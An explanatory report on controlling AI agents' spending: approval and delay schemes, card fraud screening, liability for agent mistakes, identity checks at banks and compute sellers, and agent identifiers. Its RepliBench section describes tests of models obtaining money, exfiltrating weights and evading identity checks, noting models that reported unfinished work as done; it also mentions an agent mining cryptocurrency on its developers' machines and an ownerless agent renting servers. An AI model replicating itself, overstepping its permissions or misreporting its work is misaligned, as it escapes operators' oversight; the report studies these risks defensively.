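An operator can still oversee purchases that no one approves in advance. A person can check a random sample afterwards, or the signing service can delay a payment so that someone has time to cancel it.

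| | Approval beforehand | Random checks afterwards | Delay before payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody responds | The purchase doesn't happen | The purchase has already happened | The purchase goes ahead |
| What a person can prevent | This purchase | Similar purchases later | This purchase, if they look in time |
| Effect on the agent's work | It waits for an answer | None | It waits for the full delay, unless someone releases the payment early |
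| Main weakness | Approving out of habit | The agent already has what it bought | Nights, weekends and unread notices |
| Best use for the research agent | Accounts, servers and processor time | One-cent calls | A $40 dataset from an approved seller |

Random checks let a reviewer look carefully at a few purchases without holding up the rest. Software can help find suspicious purchases, but those may not be the improper ones. GAO picked out 20 suspicious purchases in 2017 and found that all were proper, including one from a doughnut shop for a Coast Guard vessel's approved menu. Twenty is a small number, but checking only suspicious purchases would also have missed the mundane errors in GAO's random sample.

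The checks have to happen while the operator can still get its money back. A tyre company charged a Department of Agriculture card 91 times over about nine months, totalling $115,000. The bank accepted disputes only within 60 days of each charge, so by the time anyone noticed, the department could recover just $39,000. For a card with similar terms, a monthly check would be frequent enough. Most x402 payments have no dispute process, so checking them mainly helps the operator improve its rules.

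A delay works only if someone reads the notice before the delay ends. If the operator reads 60% of the notices in time and catches 80% of the bad purchases among them, they catch 48% of all bad purchases. A 12-hour delay that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday ends at 6 a.m. on Saturday, probably before anyone has seen the notice, so the service should count only working hours. The service also needs to hold the payment before signing it, and an x402 quote that is valid for 60 seconds will expire during the delay. The agent then has to request a new quote, and the service should ask a person to approve the purchase if the price has risen.

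A delay would be a poor choice for the $5 server, because the purchase would go through if nobody objected, and the server could remain for years. Delays are better suited to purchases that are neither urgent nor likely to do lasting harm. Experienced Claude Code users approve less and interrupt more, which suggests that some people would also find a delay more natural than approving every purchase.

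The operator can move a kind of purchase from one method to another as evidence accumulates. If 150 random checks of a kind of purchase find nothing wrong, the operator can reasonably conclude that fewer than 2% are bad and check less often. If a check finds a serious mistake, purchases of that kind should need approval until the operator has fixed the cause. New servers and accounts should need approval even after a long clean record, because a single bad one can do harm far out of proportion to its price.

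## Screening payments as card networks do

Approval rules catch only the purchases an operator thought to restrict. Card companies also screen every payment automatically, usually within seconds, and have decades of practice spotting stolen cards. If the research agent pays by card, its operator gets this screening without building it. Most of it is designed to detect theft, though, so it is much less useful against an agent that has permission to pay but buys the wrong thing.

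### One card payment, from the seller to the bank and back

Suppose the research agent buys a $30 block of processor time with its virtual card. Ideally, the agent never handles the card number. The card network can instead issue a token, a substitute number that works only in limited circumstances, such as with one seller or through one agent. A thief who copies the token from the seller's records can't use it elsewhere.

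Before the payment goes ahead, the card's issuer may ask the operator for extra authentication. The European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, requires this for many electronic payments and calls it strong customer authentication. The payer must supply two of three kinds of evidence: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, the approval covers only the amount and the seller that the payer specified. If the operator approves $30 for the processor company, nobody can use that approval to take $300 or to pay someone else.

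The processor company then sends the payment details to its acquirer, the bank or payment company that handles its card sales. The acquirer passes them through the card network to the issuer. The details include the amount, the seller's country and a merchant category code, a four-digit number for the seller's main line of business. Code 7995 covers betting, for example, and 7372 covers computer programming and data processing. The issuer can decline every payment in a category. Visa also lets companies block particular countries, or online payments above a set amount.

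The issuer counts recent payments too, because thieves often use a stolen card many times before its owner notices. An operator can also limit how many payments an agent makes. If the research agent never needs more than four blocks a day, a limit of four payments a day keeps a faulty agent's spending to $120 a day. Without that limit, an agent that bought a block every minute would use up the card's $400 monthly allowance in about 13 minutes.

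Software then compares the payment with the card's past use and with known frauds, and gives it a risk score that estimates how likely it is to be fraudulent. The issuer typically approves payments with low scores, declines those with high scores and may ask for authentication when the score is in between.

The approval travels back along the same route, and the seller turns on the processors. If the operator later disputes the payment, the issuer can start a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller through its acquirer. The seller can contest the chargeback with evidence, such as a record of delivery. According to Marqeta, which runs card programmes for other businesses, Visa's grounds for a dispute include goods not as described and subscriptions the customer had cancelled.

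### How much fraud gets through

The most detailed recent figures come from the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), which collect data from payment companies across the European Economic Area. Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) puts card fraud in 2024 at €1.3 billion, or 0.033% of the value of card payments (33 cents in every €1,000).

Online and other remote payments made up about 28% of card spending but 83% of card fraud. Their fraud rate was 0.091%, compared with 0.007% for in-person payments. Agents nearly always pay remotely, so the remote rate is the better starting point for them.

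Within the EEA, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the seller's acquirer was outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication, payments without it had three times the fraud rate, by value, of those with it. Card fraud rates were about 17 times higher for payments to recipients outside the EEA than for domestic payments.

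These comparisons suggest that authentication works, but they don't measure how well. They mix payments in shops with payments online, and thieves may choose foreign sellers for other reasons. The same kind of comparison is misleading for bank transfers, where authenticated transfers had a higher fraud rate than the rest. The EBA and ECB attribute this to banks requiring authentication mainly for larger or riskier transfers.

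Subscription renewals and other payments that the seller initiates are closer to what agents do, because the customer authenticates once, when setting up the arrangement, and is absent when the money moves. In the second half of 2024, the fraud rate for these payments was about 0.12%, somewhat above the rate for remote card payments as a whole. An agent that pays under a standing permission will probably face similar risks.

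Newer figures are less complete. Fraudulent payments of all kinds in Ireland rose 27.2% in 2025 to about €179 million, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026). Some of that rise may reflect more spending, since the figure is a total and not a rate. *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found* (Adams, 2026) reports that the Dutch payment company Adyen sees payment crime falling overall but shifting towards AI and misuse by customers. This misuse includes "friendly fraud", in which customers dispute purchases they did make. Agents will give these customers a new excuse, since sellers will find it hard to disprove that an agent bought something by mistake.

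### Why banks and sellers pay for screening

Companies pay to screen payments largely because they are liable for fraud losses. When a thief uses a stolen card online, the seller generally bears the loss unless the payment was authenticated, in which case the issuer generally does. In the EEA, a payment company that skips strong authentication under a legal exemption takes on liability for unauthorised payments, so it has a reason to skip authentication only when it trusts its own risk assessment.

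*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives the example of chip cards. The card industry made whichever party had not adopted chips pay for certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave banks and shops a strong reason to upgrade.

Networks also adjust these rules when the rules give someone too little reason to be careful. Authentication normally protects a seller from fraud disputes, so a careless seller could authenticate its payments and leave the issuers with the losses. According to Marqeta, since October 2025 issuers have been able to dispute even authenticated Visa payments if the seller has excessive fraud.

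Suppose a seller takes €100 million a year in online card payments and bears the whole loss from fraud. At a fraud rate of 0.091%, it loses €91,000 a year. A screen that halved this loss would save €45,500. But if the screen also wrongly refused 1% of sales, and the seller makes a 10% profit on each sale, it would lose €100,000 in profit. When a payment looks suspicious, asking the customer for authentication is often better than refusing the payment, because most honest customers can still buy.

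In 2024 customers bore about 85% of losses on bank transfers, compared with 38% on cards, so their banks had less money at stake in transfers. Banks object to taking on more of these losses. International Banker's *Digital Fraud* (2026) notes that people often expect banks to compensate victims of scams that began outside the banks' systems. The objection is reasonable when a scam starts on a social network, but the bank is still the last company that can stop the payment.

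### Why most fraud alerts are wrong

Suppose a million payments include 100 bad ones. A screen catches 90% of the bad payments and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

- **Correct alerts:** 100 × 0.90 = 90
- **False alerts:** 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- **All alerts:** 90 + 9,999 = 10,089

Fewer than one alert in 100 points to a bad payment. The screen is fairly accurate, but there are so many good payments that the 1% flagged by mistake greatly outnumber the bad ones. If a person spent a minute on each alert at $60 an hour, reviewing all of them would take 168 hours, at a cost of about $112 per bad payment caught.

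Catching more bad payments would barely improve the accuracy of the alerts. Even if the screen caught all 100, only about 1% of its alerts would be right. If its catch rate stayed the same but it flagged 0.1% of good payments rather than 1%, there would be about 1,090 alerts, and 8% of them would be right.

The result also depends heavily on how common bad payments are. The table shows the same screen applied to four groups of a million payments. For the two kinds of card payment, it uses EEA fraud rates measured by number of payments.

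| Group | Bad payments per million | Alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments in person | 30 | 10,027 | 0.3% |
| The example above | 100 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| Remote card payments | 680 | 10,605 | 5.8% |
| Purchases by a new agent that gets one in 50 wrong | 20,000 | 27,800 | 65% |

The encouraging result in the last row depends on the assumption that a fraud screen catches an agent's mistakes as well as it catches thieves. If it caught only 10% of those mistakes, 17% of its alerts would be correct and 18,000 bad purchases would go through.

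Card companies cope with false alerts partly by asking the cardholder. Ten thousand alerts might go to ten thousand people, each of whom usually knows at once whether they made the purchase. An operator, however, gets the alerts for all of its agents and doesn't remember the purchases, because it didn't make them itself. If a screen flagged 1% of the research agent's 20,000 monthly data calls, the operator would get 200 alerts a month about payments of one cent each.

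Software can handle many of these alerts. If the signing service has no record that the agent requested a payment, someone has probably stolen the card or token, and the service can freeze it without involving a person. For cheap data, screening the $200 deposit and the overall pattern of calls makes more sense than scoring each one-cent payment.

### Which controls still work when the buyer is an agent

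Simple limits carry over to agents better than controls that depend on knowing how people behave.

| Control | What it can do for the research agent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Stop a thief from using a copied credential elsewhere | Bad purchases by the agent itself |
| Category code | Block betting sites and other sellers it never needs | What it does with rented processors |
| Limit on the number of payments | Stop a faulty agent that keeps buying | A single bad purchase |
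| Risk score | Flag a change in its usual buying | A bad purchase that looks normal |
| Extra authentication | Confirm that the operator approved the amount and seller | Whether the purchase is sensible |
| Chargeback | Recover money for goods that never arrive | A wrong order that the seller delivers correctly |

Risk scores are trained mostly on purchases by people, who sleep, pause between purchases and tend to use the same few devices. The research agent may rent processors at 4 a.m. from a computer in a data centre, and a thief might do the same. Its small, rapid payments could also look like card testing, in which fraudsters try many stolen card numbers to find the ones that work. Issuers could retrain their scores to accept this pattern, but thieves could then avoid detection by imitating it.

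Keeping a separate record of each agent's normal behaviour is more promising. An agent that does one job may well be more predictable than a person. If the research agent has never bought more than two blocks in a day, a purchase of eight in one night stands out. The operator can often spot this more easily than the bank, because it knows what the agent is working on. The method is weakest when an agent is new or has just changed tasks, which is also when mistakes seem most likely.

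Because agents can pay so quickly, the issuer or signing service should refuse an agent's suspicious payments before asking the operator about them. If an issuer approves the payments and then texts the operator, an agent that pays once a second can make 3,600 more before the operator reads the text an hour later.

Category codes are a poor way to control computing power because they describe only the seller. A company that rents out processors has the same code whether its customers forecast the weather or write malicious software. Blocking that code can keep an agent from buying from computing companies, but the code wouldn't reveal that an agent was mining cryptocurrency on rented processors, as ROME did on its developers' machines.

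Many stablecoin payments are final, so the payer can't recover the money through a chargeback. Because the payer bears the loss, the other companies involved have much less reason to pay for fraud screening. An x402 facilitator, for example, doesn't lose money when an agent buys a useless dataset.

The most serious gap is that fraud controls look for payments the customer did not authorize. In the DN42 case, an issuer might have noticed the size of the bill, but the agent was using its operator's account and nobody had stolen anything.

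A hijacked agent is most like a person whom a scammer has talked into paying, because the credentials are genuine and the payment comes from the usual place. In the EEA, this kind of manipulation accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. It accounted for only about 9% of remote card fraud. PYMNTS's *Scams Capture 22.4% of Fraud Dollars as Banks Adjust Defenses* (2026) urges banks to look harder at payments that arrive with a valid login or a customer's approval. The record on scams is much less encouraging than the record on stolen cards, and it is probably the better guide to how screening will handle hijacked agents.

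### What Visa and Mastercard have built for agents

Both large card networks now have programmes that identify agents and record what their users asked for. Visa describes its programme, Intelligent Commerce, as still in development and deployment, so some features may not be available everywhere.

A company that wants its agent to use the programme first registers the agent and goes through certification. Visa has to approve the company before it moves from test data to real payments. An intermediary can also connect many agent companies through its own registration. Those companies don't have their own registration numbers, and the intermediary has to identify the right company in each request.

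A user then adds a card, and the issuer checks that it belongs to them. The user creates a passkey, a login stored on a device and usually unlocked with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Visa supplies a token that only this agent can use. In Visa's example, a customer asks an agent to find shoes, chooses a pair and confirms the purchase with a passkey. The agent requests payment credentials for that shop and price, then gives them to the shop.

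Visa checks the agent's request for credentials against Julie's instruction, then checks the shop's request for payment against the agent's request. If the shop asked for $300 instead of $100, Visa would see the mismatch before Julie paid. This is better than giving an agent a card number, because the agent can't change the amount or the shop by itself.

The comparisons are only as precise as the instruction. In Bank of America's developer documentation, the fields of such an instruction include a maximum amount, an expiry time and a description. Software can check the amount and time exactly, but someone has to judge whether a purchase fits a description such as "processor time for the climate study".

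Matching the seller can be difficult too. The agent may identify a shop by its web address, while the payment request uses the name and number the shop has with its acquirer. Visa says the programme needs a way to link the two. Without one, Visa could refuse a genuine purchase or fail to notice that the money was going to another company.

A companion system helps sellers tell approved agents from other automated visitors. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes how an approved agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests. The seller checks the signature with the agent's public key to confirm that the agent sent the request. Visa is also working with Coinbase to make the protocol compatible with x402, which could let sellers recognise agents that pay in stablecoins but wouldn't make those payments reversible.

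Mastercard similarly registers and verifies agents before they may pay on its network, and gives them "agentic tokens" to pay with. In March 2026 it added Verifiable Intent, which PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes as a tamper-resistant record of the customer's identity, their instructions and the outcome of the purchase. If a customer disputes a payment, everyone involved can consult the same record. Mastercard has published the specification and sample software for others to use, and intends Verifiable Intent to work on other payment networks.

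These records should help with friendly fraud, since a seller could show that a customer had approved the exact purchase. Like AP2's mandates, they would also help a customer whose agent had plainly ignored its instructions, but they are less useful when the instructions were vague.

Mastercard may also be adapting its risk scores. Eco, a company that writes about payment products, reports that the scores now factor in which agent is paying, where its session came from and how recently the customer gave consent. These signals could reduce false alerts about legitimate agents, but they would do little to catch a registered agent that had recent consent and bought the wrong thing.

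### Why large US banks are blocking outside agents

Banks have reacted much less warmly to agents that log in to customers' accounts. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Customers have usually given these agents their usernames and passwords, which most banks' rules forbid. Some agents have also contacted call centres.

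Mills's sources say that some agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. This is weak evidence of agents going out of control, because the sources are anonymous and also say that many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. Morgan Stanley says it has seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, gets a daily report of agents the brokerage has blocked and says there are "not many", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026).

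Blocking agents still makes sense, even if few have misbehaved. A password lets an agent do nearly everything its owner can, including moving savings to a stranger, and a bank that can't tell a helpful agent from a thief has no good way to let in only the agent. Most banks offer or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see balances but not move money. That should be enough for an agent that does budgeting.

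These blocks wouldn't affect the research agent, because it pays by card and never needs its operator's bank password. An agent that pays bills by transfer would have to wait until its bank offers limited access. Some customers will no doubt look for ways round the blocks, but it's a bad idea anyway to give an agent a password that also gives access to its operator's savings.

### Who pays when an authorised agent buys the wrong thing

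Wagman imagines an agent with $5,000 to spend on a family holiday. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every seller delivers what the agent ordered, and every payment is within the budget. Wagman points out that no rule clearly settles who should bear this loss.

In practice, the user will probably bear the loss from an agent's mistake. In the United States, Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act for debit cards and transfers from consumers' accounts. An agent's mistakes may fall under its exception for consumers who let someone else use their card, which lasts until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting payments from that person. A banking source told Dunya News that a payment can't count as unauthorised if the customer shared the login. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the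 losses to customers*, likewise argues that sharing a password moves the liability to the customer.

US law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. This limit is unlikely to help either, because use is unauthorised only if the person using the card has no actual or apparent authority to do so. A cardholder who gave the card to an agent has probably given the agent that authority.

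The EU's revised Payment Services Directive currently requires banks to refund payments that the customer did not authorise, generally unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The EBA and ECB acknowledge that correct authentication doesn't prove the customer authorised the payment. A customer whose agent exceeded a clear limit could therefore argue that they never consented to that purchase. The bank could answer that they consented when they set the agent up, and national authorities might well disagree on the answer. They already seem to interpret the rules differently, since customers' share of card fraud losses in 2024 ranged from about 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others.

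The directive also lets a consumer ask for a refund of an authorised payment made through the seller if the authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the charge was higher than the consumer could reasonably have expected. The consumer has eight weeks to ask. This might cover an open-ended charge for computing that an agent accepted, but not a holiday it booked at a fixed price for the wrong weekend.

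| What went wrong | Who probably pays in the US | Who probably pays in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a consumer's stolen card details | The issuer or seller, though the consumer may owe a small part | The same, unless the consumer was grossly negligent |
| The seller doesn't deliver, or the goods are not as described | The seller, after a chargeback | The seller, after a chargeback |
| The agent misunderstands a vague instruction | The user | The user |
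| The agent exceeds a clear limit | Probably the user | Uncertain |
| An open-ended charge is unexpectedly high | Probably the user, unless the seller broke its terms | Perhaps the seller or the bank, if the consumer asks for a refund in time |

Wagman would settle these cases in advance, for example by giving the loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. This test is sensible, but who bears the loss would depend on the mistake. The user can most cheaply prevent a loss from a vague instruction, while the agent's supplier is better placed to stop the agent from ignoring a clear one. A seller that hides misleading text for agents to read should bear the loss. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the standards will agree on how to assign losses, because each would prefer someone else to pay.

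For now, some companies avoid the problem by keeping a person involved. Wagman reports that ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase. This gives the user a chance to notice that the flights are for the wrong weekend, but it also makes it harder for them to claim afterwards that they didn't authorise the purchase.

Companies that run agents have less protection than consumers. Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts, and EU law lets banks and business customers agree to set aside many of the directive's liability rules. If the research agent belongs to a company, the card contract will largely determine who pays for the agent's mistakes. The company should read that contract before giving the agent a card, and set the card's limit at an amount it can afford to lose.

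## Checking the buyer's identity at banks and compute sellers

A card contract can assign a loss only if the bank knows who signed it. Banks find this out through an identity check, called KYC ("know your customer"). They have to check customers' identities whether or not those customers care about oversight, whereas a spending cap exists only if the operator sets one. Identity checks are therefore useful against a careless or dishonest operator, and against an agent that no longer has an operator.

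Identity checks do much less about ordinary mistakes. AWS could identify the customer in the DN42 case, but that did not reduce the bill.

### What each company has to find out

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, sets the international standard. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) summarises its tenth recommendation as requiring financial institutions to verify who their clients are, identify the beneficial owners and understand the purpose of the relationship. A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, even if the account is in a company's name.

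Countries write this standard into their own laws. In the United States, a bank that opens an account for a person must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify enough of this to be reasonably sure who the customer is. For a company, the bank generally must also identify the people who own or control it. An agent has no legal identity, so it can only use an account that a person or company has opened. A virtual card normally draws on such an account, and the issuer doesn't repeat the check when the account holder gives the card to an agent.

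Identity checks are harder to apply to stablecoins. The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025 that is due to take effect by January 2027, gives stablecoin issuers duties similar to a bank's, including identifying their customers. But an issuer's customers are the people and companies that buy tokens from it or redeem them for dollars. Someone who receives USDC from another wallet may never deal with its issuer, Circle, although Circle can still freeze the tokens.

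| Company | Whom it generally has to identify | Where an agent with no responsible person would be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The account holder and, for a company, the people behind it | When opening an account |
| Card issuer | Whoever holds the card account | When applying for the card |
| Stablecoin issuer | Customers who buy tokens from it or redeem them | When redeeming tokens, but not when receiving them from another wallet |
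| Seller of computing power | Usually nobody, apart from checks required by sanctions and export rules | Only if the seller insists on a card, a bank account or its own check |

These rules assume that a human holds the account. *SoK* points out that when an agent controls a wallet and trades on its own, the "customer" could be whoever deployed the agent, the company that made its model, or the developer of the software around that model. Criminals could use this confusion to pass money through a chain of agents and hide who owns it. When an agent spends from its operator's bank account, the operator is the customer, so the confusion matters mainly for wallets that no bank or exchange manages.

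Suppose the research agent's operator disappears and leaves it running with $600 of USDC in a wallet that only the agent controls. The agent can't open a bank account, get a card or sell its tokens on an exchange that checks identities. But it can still buy data through x402 and, as Automaton does, rent servers from a company that takes stablecoins without checking identities. It could spend the whole $600 without an identity check. Only the compute seller can stop this, and it usually has no legal duty to identify its customers.

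### What RepliBench measured in 2025

An identity check stops agents only if they can't pass it by deception. The main public measurement is *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), which tests the skills an AI model would need to copy itself across the internet without human help. It divides these skills into obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), copying the model onto new machines and staying there. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families.

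They tested five leading models. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when they used only the hardest variants. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If a seller allowed only three attempts, that chance would fall to 19%, though the model could try another seller.

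Every model failed the identity check completely in the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tests. The institute's announcement describes strong performance at navigating compute sellers' websites, choosing machines of a suitable size and handling cryptocurrency. Models also had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. The institute concluded that models would face significant barriers to using the ordinary financial system "without human enablers".

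That result may overstate or understate the models' ability to pass a bank's identity check. The institute described the system the models faced as simple, and a bank's check may well be harder. But models sometimes refused tasks, skipped steps that seemed unethical or reported finishing work they hadn't started, so a failure didn't always mean that a model lacked the skill. The institute expected later models to do substantially better on the identity check.

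### Whether identity checks still hold models back

Scores on the benchmark as a whole rose quickly. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models were still best at the early stages (obtaining money and computing power) and weakest at copying themselves onto machines and keeping access to them.

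The institute gives no separate score for identity checks in these later results. It also warns that its tasks are simplified, so success on them doesn't guarantee success against a real company. The published evidence therefore doesn't show whether identity checks still stop the best models. Models have improved a great deal since summer 2025, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's complete failure is weak evidence about a model released in late 2026. A bank or seller should assume that a check that was hard for models in 2025 may be easy now, and should test it against current models.

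Human enablers matter at least as much as the scores, because an agent doesn't need to deceive a bank if a person will open the account for it. The agents in Andon Labs' real-money trial, for example, had US bank accounts because the company running the trial provided them. An identity check can't prevent this, but it does put a person's name on the account. That person can close the account, and an investigator can contact them.

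### Proposals to check the customers of compute sellers

The best-known proposal for identity checks at compute sellers is Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's 2023 paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The paper proposes that the US government require sellers to keep records, report high-risk customers and identify customers who use very large amounts of computing. The government would set the threshold with the industry's help and revise it over time, so that the scheme covered companies developing the most advanced models but not smaller customers. It would also need staff to run the scheme and agreements with other countries.

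Part of the argument is about export controls on chips. Once a government lets a company buy a chip, it can't easily limit how the company uses it or take it back. A seller that rents out the same chip can limit how much computing each customer gets and cut a customer off at any time.

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a broader rule. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how it would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to identify customers, monitor them and report to the government. The identification requirement was meant to find foreign customers and had no minimum size. It would have affected Americans too, because a seller can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some information.

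The proposal relied on two executive orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks and one from 2023 on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, listed the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy of the text from March 2025.

The department has since taken a narrower approach. Until recently, US export controls did not stop a data centre from renting computing power to a customer who couldn't legally buy the chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, this was because of a 2009 official opinion that renting out computing over the internet was not an export. A new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence before advanced chips go to a data centre that will provide significant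 computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns or controls them indirectly. This resembles a bank's search for beneficial owners, but the rule has a high threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much calculation a set of chips can do, which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors. The research agent's eight processors, if they were H100s, would come to about 1% of the threshold.

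Large data centres will probably learn much more about their large customers under the rule, but it won't reveal who is behind an agent that rents one server. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the rule may still change.

A milder bill is before Congress. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Department of Commerce, though a company that has never asked who its customers are would have little to report.

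### Cost, privacy, small sellers and resale

The first complaint about the 2024 proposal was that it would be burdensome. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues compare the requirements to those in the financial industry. They also criticise an "expansive" definition of covered services, which included companies that deliver web pages faster or translate web addresses into the numbers computers use. Few of those services would help an agent run more copies of itself.

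Checking only customers whose orders exceed a set size would avoid much of this problem. If a check costs the seller $2, it takes up two thirds of the $3 price of a single processor-hour, and many small customers would bring in less profit than their check cost. For a customer renting 100 processors for a day, at $7,200, the check costs about 0.03% of the sale.

But a threshold that suits the training of advanced models is a poor fit for agents. Training a large model generally requires thousands of processors with fast connections between them, so it is hard to spread across many unrelated sellers, whereas copies of an agent can work separately. If every seller checked only customers with more than 100 processors, an operator could rent 50 from each of ten sellers and have 500 without an identity check. The new US rule adds up computing across linked data centres, but it wouldn't add up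 these rentals because the ten competing companies aren't linked.

A better rule for agents might depend on how the customer pays. A seller that takes a card or bank transfer can rely to some extent on the bank's identity check. A seller that accepts stablecoins from an unknown wallet would have to identify the customer itself or ask a company that has already done so. Most customers would notice no difference. The rule would not stop buyers who use stolen cards or cards that issuers sell with little checking, but it would stop the ownerless research agent with $600 in USDC.

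Privacy is a more serious objection than cost. A compute seller that collects identity documents becomes a target for thieves, and a list of who rents computing power could expose a journalist or a company's secret project. The usual reply is that the seller needn't hold the documents, because a bank or identity company could confirm that it has verified the customer, give the seller a reference number, and disclose the name only when the law requires it. The documents could then leak from fewer places, but people who need anonymity from the state would still lose it.

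Small sellers can also use such a service, paying for each check instead of building a compliance department. Foreign sellers are harder to regulate, since a customer can avoid the rules by renting from a country without them. The US has some influence abroad because so many data centres want American chips, and the November rule uses that influence. Egan and Heim proposed persuading other governments to adopt similar schemes, which will be slow. Even so, an agent that has to find a seller outside the rules has fewer choices and probably pays more.

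Resale can defeat an identity check completely. If a reseller rents 1,000 machines and rents them out one at a time, the data centre has identified only the reseller. This is why the 2024 proposal covered foreign resellers. A data centre could require each reseller to identify its own customers, keep the records and produce them on request, and could stop supplying any reseller that didn't. If a customer quietly lets somebody else's agent use a rented machine, the best the data centre can do is hold the customer responsible for whatever runs on it.

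### Letting an agent open its own accounts

Companies are making sign-up easier while governments consider making it harder. On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that agents could open Cloudflare accounts, start paid subscriptions, register domain names and put programs online for their users. It designed the system with Stripe, whose product for this is Stripe Projects.

The operator first signs in to Stripe. The agent asks for a catalogue of services and chooses one. Stripe then vouches for the operator's identity to Cloudflare. If the operator's email address already has a Cloudflare account, the operator has to grant the agent access to it. If not, Cloudflare creates an account automatically and returns a key for the agent. Stripe also sends a payment token, so that Cloudflare can charge the operator without the agent seeing a card number. A person must accept Cloudflare's terms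 of service, and the agent asks for a payment method if there isn't one. Otherwise, the agent can do everything itself.

Stripe's default limit of $100 a month with any one provider is sensible for one account, but the agent can buy from many providers. Stripe has announced that Projects is open to everyone and has 32 providers, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Render, which hosts programs. An agent that spent the full $100 with each would spend $3,200 in a month. A thief who took over the operator's Stripe login might be able to do the same, so an operator using Projects should also look for a limit on total spending.

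### Does this weaken the identity check?

Whether the new system checks identity better than an ordinary sign-up page depends on what Stripe knows about the operator, and Cloudflare's announcement doesn't specify what Stripe has verified. A business that receives money through Stripe has to go through identity checks. For such a customer, the new system is an improvement, because Stripe may know the company's legal name, owners and bank account, whereas a sign-up page might have collected an email address and a card number. A developer who signed up last week to try Projects may have given Stripe little more than that page would have asked for, in which case only the card issuer would have checked who they were.

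The arrangement therefore moves the check to a better-informed company in some cases, but in others it only passes along an email address. Cloudflare can't tell which has happened unless Stripe indicates it in its message. It would help if Stripe included what kind of check it had done and when.

More worryingly, Cloudflare says any platform with signed-in users can play the same role as Stripe, such as a company that sells a coding agent. Payment companies must by law identify many of their customers, but a coding platform may have no such duty. If Cloudflare trusted every platform equally, an agent could simply use the one with the weakest sign-up checks. Cloudflare could avoid this by giving larger limits to customers of platforms that check identities properly, and by making platforms pay for losses caused by people they should have identified.

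Even a perfect identity check would leave the operator with less control than before, because a person no longer has to open each account. Stripe can identify the operator correctly and the agent can still open an account the operator never wanted. An operator who requires approval for new accounts will need to apply that rule to Stripe Projects, because Stripe has already vouched for the request by the time it reaches Cloudflare.

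### What an agent identifier adds

A seller can see from an ordinary account who is paying, but if an operator has ten agents using one account, the seller may not be able to tell which agent made a purchase. An agent identifier is a record that names one agent and links it to the person or company responsible for it. The card networks' agent programmes include one version, and other companies are building identifiers that aren't tied to a card.

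A useful identifier could start with a company that checks the operator's identity and registers the agent. The agent would then sign its requests to sellers, as in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. The seller would also check that the registration is still active and keep the identifier with its record of the sale. If the agent later caused trouble, the seller could block it and ask the registering company to contact the operator, without needing to know the operator's name.

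*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes two recent products that cover parts of this check. Idira, which Palo Alto Networks launched in May 2026, keeps an inventory of a company's agents, gives each one credentials for a single task and revokes them when the task ends. Entrust, an identity company, announced a programme in July that is developing verifiable identities for agents and the people they act for. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites a February 2026 concept paper by NIST, the US standards agency, on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents.

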